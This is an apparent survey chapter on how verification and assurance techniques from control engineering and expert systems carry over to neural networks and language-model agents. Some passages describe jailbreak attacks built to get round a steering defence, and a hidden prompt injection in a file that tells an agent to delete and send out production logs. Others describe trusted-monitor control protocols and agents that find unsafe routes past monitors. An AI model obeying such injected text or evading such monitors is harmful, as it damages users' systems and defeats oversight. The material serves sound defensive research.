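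Automated program proof survived the shift to learned networks in adapted form. Researchers rebuilt constraint solving and abstract interpretation to work on neural networks, and both can still prove that a property holds for every input in a region. But the region is usually tiny, and the properties capture much less of what the system is meant to do than those engineers could prove about a conventional program.

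### Why these proofs don't reach language models

Verifiers still struggle with the smallest version of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, even though its 124 million parameters are fewer than those of the largest network in the competition. Language models are transformers, which multiply varying quantities together to determine which words bear on which. These products are harder to enclose between straight lines than a ReLU is. Huang, Wei and colleagues developed tighter bounds for transformers in *Parameterized Abstract Interpretation for Transformer Verification*, but the competition's transformer benchmark uses image networks with at most 76,000 parameters.

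Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, say that verifiers do not yet scale to a full language model, so they analysed GPT-2 one layer at a time. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) does cover the whole of GPT-2, but GPT-3 was already more than a thousand times larger in 2020. The paper tests whether the model's predicted next word stays the same under very small changes to the numbers that encode its input. At one size of change, the method certified 20 of 50 samples. These certificates rest partly on testing, because the method multiplies part of its estimate by a safety factor of two, chosen after a smaller factor allowed some wrong verdicts in trials.

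Faster verifiers would not be enough, because models lack many of the properties they could check. Ladner and Althoff found that replacing one word with a synonym changed GPT-2's predicted next word in 21% of cases, and no verifier could prove the model robust in those cases. Most users also wouldn't mind if a model worded an answer differently, as long as both answers were true.

People want to know whether a model is honest and avoids causing harm, but nobody has a formal specification of either. For ACAS Xu, the property to prove is an inequality between scores. A specification of honesty would have to define, for any text, what the text claims, whether the model has reason to believe it, and whether a true but selective answer would mislead the reader. A developer could train a second network to score answers for harm and try to prove that the model's answers always score low. But the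 proof would only be about those scores, so it would still hold if the second network mistakenly gave harmful answers low scores.

One benchmark in the competition is a small example of this problem. It concerns classifiers that recognise when a user is asking whether a chatbot is human, or asking for medical advice. Another model first turns each sentence into 30 numbers. The researchers collect paraphrases of a sentence, draw the smallest box that contains their numbers, and try to prove that the classifier gives the right answer everywhere in the box. The classifier has only about 4,000 parameters, so the calculation is manageable. But the box may leave out a paraphrase nobody thought of, or contain a sentence with a different meaning.

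### Proofs of what a model writes

Developers can avoid most of these difficulties by proving something about a model's output. If a language model writes a program or a mathematical argument, it can also write a formal proof, and a conventional program can check each step. Lean, a widely used language for such proofs, checks them with a small core program. Nobody has to trust or understand the model, because Lean rejects faulty proofs, even convincing ones.

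People rarely wrote such proofs because they took enormous human effort, according to *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026). AI has reduced that effort quickly. *Provably Safe AI*, a talk by the physicist Max Tegmark, reports tests in which language models had to write a program from a formal specification and prove it correct. They succeeded on 27% of tasks in Lean, 44% in Rust and 82% in Dafny, a language in which a solver fills in many proof steps. The tasks differed between languages, so the figures are not strictly comparable. In a related test, models' success at verification in Dafny rose from 68% to 96% within a year.

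AI progressed as fast in mathematics. In 2025 Aristotle, a system from the company Harmonic, solved five of the six problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad with proofs in Lean. In January 2026 it turned GPT-5.2's solution to an open problem posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős into a Lean proof. AI systems have since moved on to much harder problems.

Lean guarantees only that the proof establishes the formal statement. In November 2025 Aristotle proved what seemed to be another open Erdős problem, but mathematicians noticed that the formal statement was easier than the question in the original paper. The same can happen with code. Suppose a specification for a sorting program says only that the output must be in ascending order. A program that always returns an empty list meets it. The specification must add that the output contains the same items as the input. For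 sorting, that completes it, but most software is harder to describe. Meyer (2025), in *AI for software engineering*, names the difficulty of specifying goals as one of the two main obstacles to having AI write programs. (The other is that models make things up.)

### Deploying only what comes with a proof

Some researchers want to make such proofs a condition of using powerful AI. Tegmark argues in his talk that people could use powerful networks to write conventional programs with proofs, then run those programs instead of the networks. His group is working on a proof for the messaging app Signal. In 2024 Tegmark, Seshia, Yoshua Bengio and others proposed a broader approach called guaranteed safe AI. It requires a mathematical model of the world, a specification of acceptable outcomes, and a verifier that shows that the AI's actions meet the specification in that model. The guarantee may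 be only an upper limit on the probability of harm.

The model of the world and the specification correspond to the environment model and the property that Seshia and colleagues listed among the inputs to verification in 2016, and they are no easier to supply here. For an assistant that gives advice, the model of the world would have to include how people respond to what they read. The model need not be accurate if it errs on the side of caution, as abstract interpretation does, but a cautious model of human behaviour must allow for almost any reaction to almost any text, so the verifier would reject nearly everything. The approach looks much more promising for a program that controls a pump or encrypts a message.

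Another objection is that a strict rule would ban every current language model, since none has such a proof, and would give an advantage to developers who ignored it. Tegmark's version partly addresses this objection by letting developers keep using general models to make tools. The loss to users would then depend on how much of language models' current work verified programs could do. They could probably do a good deal of data processing and control, but not open-ended conversation or research.

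Developers can prove properties of the conventional software around a model, such as that it never lets an agent read files outside one folder. Such a proof holds whatever the model outputs, as long as the hardware and operating system behave as assumed. It doesn't show that the agent will use the files inside that folder well.

Automated program proof is rated "confined" at the shift to language models because engineers still prove properties of conventional programs but can't prove much about how a language model itself will behave. AI now writes many of the conventional programs and their proofs. Plan validation kept a higher rating because VAL was always meant to check a planner's output, whereas Rushby and Whitehurst hoped to verify the AI program itself.

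## Keeping a controller stable and within safe limits

A proof about a program covers only what the program computes. Engineers who build controllers must also show what happens to the aircraft, pump or robot that the program controls. They can often write equations for how the machine responds, and four of the seventeen techniques depend on these equations.

### Lyapunov functions

In 1892 the Russian mathematician Aleksandr Lyapunov published a way to prove, without solving a system's equations, that the system settles down. The idea comes from energy, which a pendulum with friction keeps losing until it hangs still. A Lyapunov function V is any quantity that, like this energy, is zero at the target, positive everywhere else, and always falling until the system reaches the target.

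Suppose x is the gap between a room's temperature and its target, and a controller halves the gap every minute:

x(t+1) = 0.5x(t)

Taking V = x², we get

V(t+1) = (0.5x(t))² = 0.25V(t)

so V drops to a quarter at each step. If the gap starts at 8 degrees, V goes from 64 to 16, 4 and 1. The calculation works for every x, so the room approaches its target from any starting temperature. This is obvious for a gap that halves, but the same method works for a robot arm whose equations nobody can solve.

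The conclusion holds only if the equation is correct. If an open window adds one degree to the gap every minute, the gap settles at two degrees (half of two, plus one) and V stops falling. Finding V can also be hard. *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (Wei, Krishnamurthy and Khorrami, 2026) traces attempts to compute such functions back to the 1950s and describes automatic construction for nonlinear systems in general as still an open question.

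### Gain and phase margins

Margins measure how wrong the equation can be before the loop becomes unstable. The controller above corrects a fraction k = 0.5 of the gap each minute, so the gap x follows x(t+1) = x(t) − kx(t). If the heater turns out to be four times as powerful as the engineer thought, k is effectively 2. A gap of 8 then alternates between 8 and −8 forever, and with any more power the swings grow. The gain margin is the factor by which the loop's strength can increase before the gap stops shrinking, so here it is 4.

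The phase margin measures how much delay the loop can tolerate. If the controller acts on readings that are two minutes old, the room still settles after some swings, but with readings three minutes old the swings grow. Engineers express this tolerance as an angle, with 360 degrees for a full cycle of the oscillation. This loop has a phase margin of about 76 degrees, and each minute of delay uses up about 29 degrees. For aircraft, engineers commonly require a gain margin of at least 2 and a phase margin of at least 45 degrees.

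Each margin covers a single error, with everything else as expected. With readings two minutes old, a heater 24% stronger than expected makes the example unstable, even though its gain margin without delay is 4. Both margins are also limited to linear loops, in which doubling the input doubles the response.

### Reachable sets and barriers

A robot that would eventually settle at its charging station may still hit a wall on the way. Reachability analysis checks for this by computing the set of states the system could be in at each step. Suppose the temperature gap starts between 6 and 8 degrees, and each minute it halves and then draughts shift it by up to one degree either way. After one minute it lies between 2 and 5 degrees, after two between 0 and 3.5, and after three between −1 and 2.75, so it never reaches 10. With many variables these sets take complicated shapes, so programs enclose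 them in simpler shapes, and the over-estimates can build up from step to step.

A barrier certificate avoids computing the sets. *BarrierBench* (2025), a collection of test problems for language models that propose such certificates, defines one as a function B that is zero or less at every permitted starting point, is positive in every unsafe state, and never increases from one step to the next. A system that starts with B at or below zero can therefore never reach an unsafe state.

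Engineers can also use the idea to correct commands while a machine is running. The function is then called a control barrier function. Suppose a slow robot is 8 metres from a wall, and the engineer lets this safety margin h shrink by at most a quarter per step:

h(t+1) ≥ 0.75h(t)

At least 6 metres remain after one step, 4.5 after two, and about 0.45 after ten. The margin never reaches zero. If a planning program commands a 3-metre move on the first step, a filter cuts it to 2 metres, but leaves smaller moves unchanged.

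The engineer has to choose h so that the machine can always obey the rule. A vehicle travelling at 10 metres per second that can brake at 5 metres per second squared needs 10 metres to stop. If it is 8 metres from a wall, no command can prevent a crash. For this vehicle, h should be the distance to the wall minus the stopping distance, so h is already −2 metres at that point.

### Backup controllers

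"Using Simplicity to Control Complexity", a 2001 article by the computer scientist Lui Sha, describes Simplex, a design he and his colleagues developed in the 1990s. An advanced controller normally runs the machine, and a simple, thoroughly checked controller serves as a backup. A monitor tracks the machine's state and switches to the backup before the machine reaches a state from which the backup couldn't recover it. Sha's examples included the Boeing 777, whose backup control laws came from the older 747.

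An engineer can use a Lyapunov function V to decide when the monitor should switch to the simple controller. The engineer finds a level c such that every state with V below c is safe. The simple controller keeps V falling, so if it takes over while V is below c, V stays below c. The monitor must switch before the advanced controller can push V past c, allowing for the time between checks. The engineer has to verify the simple controller, the monitor and the equations of the machine, but not the advanced controller.

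### The X-15's self-adjusting controller

The X-15 rocket aircraft flew from thick air to the edge of space, where its control surfaces had almost no effect. A gain that suited one altitude was wrong at another, so one of the three aircraft had an adaptive controller that set its own gain in flight. According to NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971), the controller raised the gain until the aircraft began to oscillate on the verge of instability, then kept the oscillation below a preset size, deliberately leaving almost no gain margin.

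With this system, the aircraft responded in nearly the same way throughout its aerodynamic flight, and the designers did not need accurate knowledge of its aerodynamics. The system was highly reliable over 65 flights. But NASA reported that pilots' commands and stray signals sometimes lowered the gain at the wrong moment. At other times the gain stayed above the critical level, and the aircraft's motions grew because of mechanical nonlinearities and electrical saturation.

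On 15 November 1967 the X-15 crashed, killing its pilot, Michael Adams. Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky reconstruct the sequence in *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program*. After an electrical disturbance, the aircraft drifted off its heading as it climbed to 266,000 feet (81 kilometres), then entered a spin at five times the speed of sound. Adams recovered from the spin at 118,000 feet, but the aircraft was now diving upside down. The controller began to oscillate, which prevented recovery from the dive, and the aircraft broke apart.

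The controller could prevent instability only if lowering the gain stopped an oscillation in time. Lowering the gain probably failed because it depended on control surfaces that could follow their commands. Once a surface reaches its maximum speed or deflection, it no longer responds in proportion to the command.

Dydek and colleagues simulated a related failure, a sudden loss of 80% of control effectiveness on one side of the tail. The simulated aircraft also drifted and spun, but unlike Adams's aircraft, it did not recover from the spin. They conclude that with a modern adaptive controller, the X-15 would have completed all of its roughly 200 flights safely. This is a large claim to base on a simulation of an assumed failure. Orr, Statler and Barshi (2014), in *The X-15 3-65 Accident*, worked from reconstructed flight data and put more weight on the combination of electrical, control and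 instrument failures. These failures affected Adams's decisions as well as the aircraft's motion, and a better controller would not have corrected the misleading instruments.

Starting around 1970, control theorists shifted their focus from adaptive controllers that performed well to ones they could prove stable, often using Lyapunov functions. By 1980, several groups had such proofs.

### Rohrs and the missing lag

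Charles Rohrs and colleagues at MIT showed in papers from 1982 and 1985 that these controllers, which had been proved stable, could become unstable on realistic machines. The proofs allowed the numbers in a machine's equations to be unknown, but assumed that the designer knew how many variables the equations needed. Real machines always have some fast extra motion that designers leave out of the equations, such as the bending of a part or the lag of a valve.

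In Rohrs's best-known example, the designer models a machine as taking about a second to respond, but the real machine has an extra lag with time constants of about a fifteenth of a second. The lag makes the loop unstable at any feedback gain above about 17, whereas without it the loop would stay stable however high the gain. In simulations, a small persistent disturbance kept the measured error from disappearing, so the controller slowly raised its gain, and the system became unstable after a long period of good behaviour.

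The proofs were mathematically correct, but they assumed a machine without the extra lag. Karl Åström analysed the examples in 1983 and traced part of the problem to test signals that gave the controller too little information to adapt correctly. Researchers responded by changing the adaptation rules. Some controllers stopped adapting when the error was small enough to be noise, and others capped their gains or pulled them back towards moderate values. The new proofs usually gave weaker guarantees, for example that the error would stay within some bound rather than disappear.

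### Neural networks on an F-15

In the 2000s NASA flew a modified F-15 in which a neural network adjusted the commands of a conventional controller. Engineers simulated a jammed stabilator, one half of the horizontal tail, to test whether the network could compensate. Pitch response generally improved, but pilots tended to set off oscillations in roll. Such oscillations occur when a pilot's corrections are mistimed relative to the aircraft's response.

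The usual stability analysis treats the pilot's commands as an outside input. This assumption is probably the one that failed, because a pilot who reacts to the aircraft's roll adds a second feedback loop with its own delay. In addition to the analysis, NASA used a limiter to monitor the network's commands, and the aircraft went back to its conventional controller if those commands changed too much or too fast.

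NASA later tested simpler adaptive controllers on an F/A-18. Engineers needed a substitute for the phase margin, which does not apply to a controller that keeps changing. They added delay to a simulated loop until it failed and called that amount of delay the time-delay margin.

Gain and phase margins are therefore rated "confined" at the shift to learned networks. An engineer can approximate a network controller with a linear one near a single operating point and calculate its margins there, but these cover only small movements around that point. A time-delay margin found by simulation could count as an adapted phase margin, but it replaces a calculation with a test and covers only the conditions someone tried. Gain and phase margins are rated "confined" again at the shift to language models, because engineers still compute them for motors and aircraft, but a language model has no linear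 loop whose gain they could measure.

### Networks that propose and solvers that check

Neural networks have made it easier to find Lyapunov functions. A network learns a candidate function V, and a solver searches for states where V violates the Lyapunov conditions. Any such states are added to the training data, and the cycle repeats until the solver finds none. The proof comes from the solver, so errors in the network's earlier candidates don't affect it.

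*Hyperlyve* (Yarbrough, Wayment and colleagues, 2026) represents V with a ReLU network, which divides the possible states into regions. V is linear within each region, so if it is positive at the corners, it is positive throughout. The solver still has to check, region by region, that V falls everywhere under the machine's true equations. In one example, an early candidate failed in ten of sixteen regions.

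| System | Variables in its state | Network as controller | Average time for the whole process |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inverted pendulum | 2 | Yes | 11 seconds |
| Lorenz equations | 3 | No | 43 seconds |
| Robot arm with two joints | 4 | Yes | 53 minutes |
| Epidemic spreading among ten places | 10 | No | 77 seconds |

The proof for the arm covers joint angles within 22.5 degrees of its target position. When Yarbrough and colleagues gave the finished function for the arm to α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck, the two best programs in the 2026 verification competition, neither could check it within an hour. Hyperlyve checked it in 143 seconds. But the number of regions can grow exponentially, and Yarbrough and colleagues prove that the general problem is co-NP-complete, so probably no method is fast in every case.

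Classical control also helps to train these networks. In *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions*, Ledesma Martin and Pauli (2026) train a controller and its Lyapunov function V together. Starting from random weights often fails, so the network first learns to imitate a conventional linear controller. They also choose forms of V that are positive by design, which leaves the solver only one condition to check. The solver cannot check this condition very close to the target, where V hardly falls, so they exclude a small area around it. Their proof can therefore show that the system gets close to the target, but not that it converges to it.

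A proof about a learned controller still depends on the equations, as it did in Rohrs's examples. In one benchmark from the competition that Ladner and colleagues report on, verifiers must determine whether a learned controller keeps a drone stable. A second network simulates the drone's motion, trained to imitate the real equations in a form that is easier for verifiers to handle. The result applies to a real drone only as far as this imitation is accurate. Wei and colleagues partly address the problem by allowing for disturbances up to a stated size. They prove that the system ends up within some distance of its target, as the room with the open window does, but someone still has to choose the right limit for the disturbance.

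Lyapunov proofs were adapted to learned networks. A solver can still prove stability for every state in a region, but so far only for systems with a few variables, and often with a small area left out. Since the shift to language models, engineers have continued to use these proofs, but only for physical machines, because a conversation has no equation of motion and no single state where it should settle.

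Researchers check barrier functions in much the same way. *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* (2025) checks them with the straight-line bounds that verifiers use on other networks. Reachability analysis also carries over, but its over-estimates now come from both the network and the machine and compound each time the controller acts. Reachability and barrier certificates are therefore rated "adapted" at this shift too.

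### Runtime assurance in aviation

Backup controllers needed much less rebuilding. Since 2014, some US Air Force F-16s have carried a system that prevents crashes into the ground. It continually calculates whether the aircraft could still escape by rolling upright and pulling up, and takes over at the last moment if the pilot has not acted. The pilot has the role of Sha's advanced controller, and the system does not need to predict what the pilot will do.

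Aviation engineers call this approach runtime assurance. The standards body ASTM published a standard for it, F3269, for drones in 2017 and broadened it to other aircraft in 2021. The standard describes how a monitor and a recovery function can keep an aircraft within limits when it contains a "complex function" that engineers cannot check by the usual means. A neural network is an obvious candidate. The monitor and the recovery function still need the evidence that aviation software certification requires.

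This is the arrangement Sha described, with a network as the advanced controller, so the backup-controller technique survived the shift to learned networks unchanged. The guarantee still requires a simple controller that can bring the machine to safety from every state the monitor allows. Such a controller may be hard to find for crowded airspace or a busy road.

### A physical state for language models

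A barrier or a monitor needs a state to measure. A robot's state is its position and speed, but researchers working with language models have had to choose a substitute.

In *BarrierSteer*, Tran, Verma and colleagues (2026) adjust the model's hidden state, the long list of numbers that one of its layers computes as the model writes each word. They train a classifier to separate the hidden states that occur during safe answers from those during harmful ones, and treat the dividing line as a barrier. When the hidden state is on the harmful side, they use a formula to calculate a small change that moves it towards the safe side.

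Standard attacks on Ministral-8B produced harmful answers in 51% of attempts without BarrierSteer and in under 1% with it. Attacks designed to get around the defence still succeeded in 20% of attempts, down from 74%. On Gemma-2-9B, they succeeded in 53%, down from 70%. On the small model Qwen2-1.5B, the strongest steering setting cut the success rate of such attacks from 62% to 3%, but refusals of harmless requests rose from 28% to 77%.

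Tran and colleagues say that this is not a worst-case guarantee. The classifier learned from a limited set of examples, and the model's later layers can turn an apparently safe hidden state into harmful text. Their equation of motion is also only an approximation that holds for a single step. The engineer working with the robot near the wall knows where the wall is and how the robot moves. BarrierSteer has to estimate both the boundary of the safe region and how the hidden state moves, so its barrier functions lack most of the assurance they provide for the robot.

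Agents offer a better substitute, because their actions change things that a program can inspect, such as files, bookings and permissions. *Provably Secure Agent Guardrail* (2026) treats this environment as the state and proposes to reject any action whose result would break a rule. *Soteria* (2026) uses rules about the sequence of actions. For example, an agent may cancel a reservation only if it has already looked it up.

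NASA engineers used similar rules to test K9, an experimental planetary rover, in the early 2000s. Menzies and Pecheur describe how the engineers turned each test plan into statements about what should happen and in what order. A monitoring program then checked these statements while the rover's 35,000-line controller ran. It found a possible deadlock, a data race (two tasks using the same data without coordination) and a mistake in how the controller interpreted plans, which had also occurred in field tests. Such monitoring works on very large programs but covers only the runs that take place.

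Rules that block single actions may not protect a whole task. Dantas and colleagues consider monitoring the most mature way to enforce safety in language-model agents, but find that its guarantees cover only single steps or short sequences. In one study of customer-service tasks that they review, monitors blocked 94% of unsafe actions. Yet in most settings agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly, because the agents found other unsafe routes. Results from this one study may not hold elsewhere.

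*Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Baheri and Wei, 2026) tries to keep the chance of irreversible harm over a whole task below a chosen limit. The method describes the state by a few yes-or-no facts, such as whether the agent can write files, whether it is in a protected folder and whether someone has confirmed the change. Logs of earlier work are used to estimate how likely each action is to lead from one state to another. The method then blocks enough actions to stay below the limit even if the worst possible model is choosing the actions and the true probabilities are the worst ones consistent with the logs.

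This is a form of reachability analysis that gives a probability instead of a certainty. If the logs contain too few examples of an action, the method allows for every outcome the engineer has listed as possible. A simpler method, which assumed the logs showed every possible outcome, certified zero risk because they contained no accidents. It then failed every time against a hostile agent.

Baheri and Wei tested one such filter in a small simulated file system with a scripted agent and three language models, each at two settings of randomness. In 30% of episodes, on average, a file contained a hidden instruction to delete the production logs and send them out. The share of episodes that ended in harm ranged from none to 85% without the filter, depending on the agent, and was zero across all 1,050 episodes with it. With randomness turned off, the largest model completed 55% of its tasks with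 or without the filter, and a smaller one improved from 3% to 39% because the filter made it go back for a confirmation it had skipped. The smallest model completed no tasks either way.

The guarantee applies to any model behind the filter, so developers can replace the model without repeating the calculation. But the guarantee depends on the yes-or-no facts including everything relevant to what happens next. When Baheri and Wei removed the fact about confirmation, a statistical test on the logs detected the problem, but passing such a test doesn't prove that the list of facts is complete. Someone also has to list every possible result of each action and decide which count as harm. That is feasible for six kinds of command in a file system, but much harder for an agent that can run any program or write to anyone.

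Reachability and barrier methods are rated adapted at the shift to language models because of this work on agents. The method still accounts for every permitted sequence of actions, but it uses a short list of facts and a set of estimated probabilities in place of the engineer's equations. When a language model directs a robot, engineers can also put an ordinary barrier function underneath it, as *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026) proposes. This filter limits the robot's movements but not what the model writes.

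The backup in Baheri and Wei's system stops the agent and hands control to a person. This is safe in their file system, but an agent that stops halfway through moving a company's database may leave it unusable. In 2023 researchers at Redwood Research tested something closer to Simplex. A weaker, more trusted model judged how suspicious a stronger model's code looked and rewrote the most suspicious parts. Both the monitor and the backup were language models, whereas Sha's design required components simple enough to verify. Backup controllers are therefore rated adapted at this shift. Developers can still limit a model they don't trust, but outside a few well-defined environments they have no proof that the monitor will act in time or that the backup is safe.

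## Checking a system's probabilities

The filter that Baheri and Wei put around an agent limits the chance of harm only if its probabilities are sound. Builders of diagnostic programs faced the same problem decades earlier, when most of their probabilities came from an expert's judgement. Sensitivity analysis measures how much an answer changes when one of those probabilities changes. Proper scoring rules compare forecasts with outcomes, and evidence-conflict measures identify cases that may not fit the model at all.

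### Why certainty factors gave way to probabilities

MYCIN used certainty factors instead of probabilities. Most of its rules carried one, a number from −1 to 1 for how much the evidence should lower or raise belief in the conclusion. Shortliffe, who helped devise these factors, later explained in his foreword to Heckerman's *Probabilistic Similarity Networks* (1991) that researchers in the early 1970s thought formal probability would require false assumptions of independence, too many numbers from experts, and too much computation.

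Certainty factors were easy to combine. If two rules supported a conclusion with factors a and b, the program computed a + b − ab. In an example from Heckerman's *The Certainty-Factor Model* (1992), two neighbours phone Mr Holmes to say that his burglar alarm is ringing. Their calls support "alarm" with factors of 0.5 and 0.9, which combine to 0.95. A rule from "alarm" to "burglary" with a factor of 0.99 then gives "burglary" a factor of 0.94.

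If earthquakes also set off the alarm and Holmes hears about one on the radio, a burglary should become less likely, because the earthquake explains the alarm. But the rules lead from the news to the earthquake, then to the alarm and then to a burglary, so the news counts as evidence for a burglary, again with a factor of about 0.94. The formula can also count the same evidence several times. Three news reports with factors of 0.5 each combine to 0.875, even if all three journalists copied the story from one source. A Bayesian network can avoid both errors because its graph records which events depend on which.

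In 1985 Heckerman, in *Probabilistic Interpretations for MYCIN's Certainty Factors*, found that the factors' original definition also made the order of the evidence matter. Starting from a probability of 0.4, a supporting factor of 0.7 and an opposing one of −0.5 give 0.41 if the supporting evidence comes first and 0.76 if the opposing evidence does. He showed that certainty factors could be redefined in terms of probabilities, but only with strong independence assumptions. Researchers had rejected probability partly because of such assumptions and hadn't noticed that certainty factors relied on them too.

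MYCIN still gave good advice, and an experiment from 1979 helps explain why. According to *Uncertainty and Evidential Support*, a chapter by MYCIN's developers, Clancey and Cooper took the ten meningitis cases from the blind evaluation and rounded all certainty factors to coarser scales. When they allowed only 0, 0.5 and 1 (and their negatives), the list of suspected organisms changed in nine cases, but the recommended drugs stayed the same in seven. One drug often works against many organisms, so a rough diagnosis was good enough. Errors in the certainty factors would have mattered more in a program that had to name a single disease.

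### Pathfinder

Pathfinder, one such program, helped pathologists diagnose over 60 diseases from what they saw in slides of lymph nodes. An early study, Heckerman's *An Empirical Comparison of Three Inference Methods* (1988), used 24 usable cases to compare ways of combining the evidence. Ordinary probability and a close relative of certainty factors each matched the expert's diagnosis in 17 of them. The expert rated the probabilities higher, but the difference was only weakly significant. This was little evidence that certainty factors worked worse in practice, so the case against them was mainly theoretical.

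The first version of Pathfinder treated the features on a slide as independent once the disease was known. The second used a Bayesian network to record how features depended on one another. *An Evaluation of the Diagnostic Accuracy of Pathfinder* (Heckerman and Nathwani, 1991) reports that this network contained 74,854 probabilities. Heckerman and Nathwani grouped diseases that a feature could not distinguish, so Nathwani, the project's expert, had to supply only 13,736 probabilities.

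To compare the versions, a pathologist who was not an expert on lymph nodes entered the features she saw in 53 cases. Nathwani rated each version's probabilities from 0 to 10 without knowing which version had produced them, and the second scored about one point higher. He also gave his own probabilities for each case from the same features. The best diagnosis under his probabilities matched the first version's in 47 cases and the second's in 50.

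Mistaking Hodgkin's disease for mononucleosis may kill the patient, whereas many other errors lead only to a few weeks of unnecessary antibiotics. Heckerman and Nathwani therefore measured mistakes in micromorts, or one-in-a-million chances of death. Nathwani imagined having each disease and stated what risk of immediate death he would accept to escape a given misdiagnosis. Using the second version of the network instead of the first saved about 300 micromorts per case. He valued a micromort at $20, so the improvement was worth about $6,000 per case. The second version had taken about 40 hours longer to build. With so few disagreements, however, there was still an 8% chance of a more extreme difference arising by luck.

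Heckerman and Nathwani conclude that the second version was at least as accurate as its expert. But Nathwani had supplied the program's knowledge, the reference diagnoses and the value of each mistake, so the study mostly shows that the network could reproduce his judgement. They chose this design because, in a separate study that used the patients' true diseases, the non-expert's errors in reading slides had hidden any difference between the versions.

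Pathfinder overcame the practical objection to probability, which was that nobody had built a successful expert system with it. Heckerman (2023) recalls in *Heckerthoughts* that this was critics' main remaining argument. This is a participant's account, but Shortliffe, who had more reason to resist, wrote in 1991 that Heckerman's work had convinced him. *From Certainty Factors to Belief Networks*, which the two wrote together, recommends replacing Shortliffe's own method with Bayesian networks.

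### Sensitivity analysis

Nobody can estimate 13,736 probabilities exactly, so builders needed to know which errors mattered. Suppose a disease affects 1% of people, and a test catches 90% of cases but gives a positive result for 5% of healthy people. Among 10,000 people, 90 of the 100 who are ill test positive, and so do 495 of the 9,900 who are healthy. A person who tests positive therefore has a 90/585 chance, or about 15%, of being ill.

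If the false-positive rate is 1%, only 99 healthy people test positive, and the answer rises to 90/189, or about 48%. If the test instead catches 99% of cases and the false-positive rate stays at 5%, the answer rises only to 17%. The false-positive rate is therefore the more useful number to check if there is time for only one.

With x as the false-positive rate, the answer is

P(ill, given a positive test) = 0.009 / (0.009 + 0.99x)

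*Making Sensitivity Analysis Computationally Efficient* (Kjærulff and van der Gaag, 2000) uses the fact that every probability in a Bayesian network affects an answer in this general way, as one linear function of x divided by another. A program therefore needs only a few constants to draw the whole curve. The paper's method finds the constants for all the probabilities in three passes through the network, whereas varying each number by hand takes thousands of runs. An earlier method computed only the slope at the current value. In this example, the slope at 5% would predict an answer of about 26% for a false-positive rate of 1%, but the true answer is 48%.

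In 1990 Ng and Abramson changed all of Pathfinder's conditional probabilities at once by adding random noise. The original network diagnosed 59 of 60 classic cases correctly, but noise with a standard deviation of only 0.05 cut the success rate to 71%. A year later, in *A Sensitivity Analysis of Pathfinder*, they traced this drop partly to their mistake of adding noise even to probabilities of 0 and 1, which the expert had used for impossible or certain events. Very small probabilities are also sensitive to noise, because a change from 0.001 to 0.01 makes a finding ten times as likely.

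In the new study, the researchers left 0 and 1 alone and made smaller changes near both ends of the scale. Their largest bell-curve noise typically changed a probability of one half by about 0.06, similar to the amount that had done so much damage before. Pathfinder still got 90% of cases right. It evidently depended more on the expert's knowledge of what was impossible or very rare than on exact percentages elsewhere.

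This does not show that Bayesian networks in general tolerate errors. Kjærulff and van der Gaag criticise other experiments for averaging results over many cases, which can hide large swings in individual ones. They also cite a study of real patients in which some answers were highly sensitive. Researchers are still developing the method for Bayesian networks, for example in *Global Sensitivity Analysis of Uncertain Parameters in Bayesian Networks* (2024).

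Training a neural network already involves this calculation, since it computes how the error changes with each weight many thousands of times over. But no doctor can say whether a particular weight should be 0.03 or 0.04, so knowing that the error is sensitive to that weight doesn't tell anyone which piece of knowledge to check. Engineers do something like Clancey and Cooper's experiment when they round a language model's weights to 16 possible values to save memory, often with little loss of accuracy. They learn that the model works without exact weights, but not which of its medical information is doubtful.

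Researchers also vary the wording of a prompt to see whether a language model's answer changes. This tests how the model responds to its input but doesn't show which part of its knowledge is wrong. Sensitivity analysis is confined at both shifts, because its purpose was to point an expert to a number they could correct.

### Proper scoring rules

Nathwani's ratings could not show whether diseases that Pathfinder gave a 70% chance were present 70% of the time. Forecasters are well calibrated if their probabilities match the outcomes in this way at every level of confidence. Checking calibration requires only the forecasts and the outcomes.

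The meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed a score for weather forecasts in 1950. The penalty is the square of the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. For example, a doctor who states a 70% chance that a patient is ill gets a penalty of 0.09 if the patient is ill and 0.49 if not.

| Stated probability | Penalty if ill | Penalty if healthy | Average penalty the doctor expects |
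|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 70% | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.21 |
| 100% | 0 | 1 | 0.30 |

If the doctor believes the probability is p but states q, the expected penalty is (q − p)² + p(1 − p). The first term is zero only when q equals p, so the doctor does best by stating what they believe. Statisticians call a score with this property a proper scoring rule. Without the squaring, a doctor who believed 70% would expect a penalty of 0.42 for stating 70% and only 0.30 for stating 100%, so the score would reward exaggeration.

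Ng and Abramson summarised their results with a version of the same rule that covers all the diseases at once. Pathfinder scored 0.88 out of 1 with its original probabilities, and 0.83 with the largest bell-curve noise in the second study.

Scoring rules transferred easily to neural networks, which already attached a probability to each answer. In 2017 Chuan Guo and colleagues at Cornell found that these probabilities had become less reliable as networks grew. Modern networks were overconfident, while a small one from the 1990s was well calibrated. In one image classifier, confidence and accuracy differed by about 17 percentage points on average. Dividing the network's raw scores by a single number, chosen using separate images, cut the gap to about one point without changing any answers.

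The networks had become overconfident even though their training used a proper scoring rule. Such a rule encourages accurate confidence only on the data it is applied to. A large network can learn to classify nearly all its training images correctly, which justifies near-certainty on those images but not on new ones. Proper scoring rules survived this shift intact, and they revealed overconfidence that accuracy figures alone had not shown.

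### Confidence and guessing in language models

Testers can measure a language model's confidence by reading the probability it assigns to an answer or by asking it to state a percentage. OpenAI reported in 2023 that GPT-4's internal probabilities on multiple-choice questions were well calibrated after its initial training on text, but much less so after the further training that made it an assistant.

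Language models often state confidence percentages that are too high, according to *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026). The paper describes a method that improves calibration by reading a model's internal estimate of its accuracy and adjusting the stated confidence to match. Other researchers use proper scoring rules to train models to state more accurate percentages.

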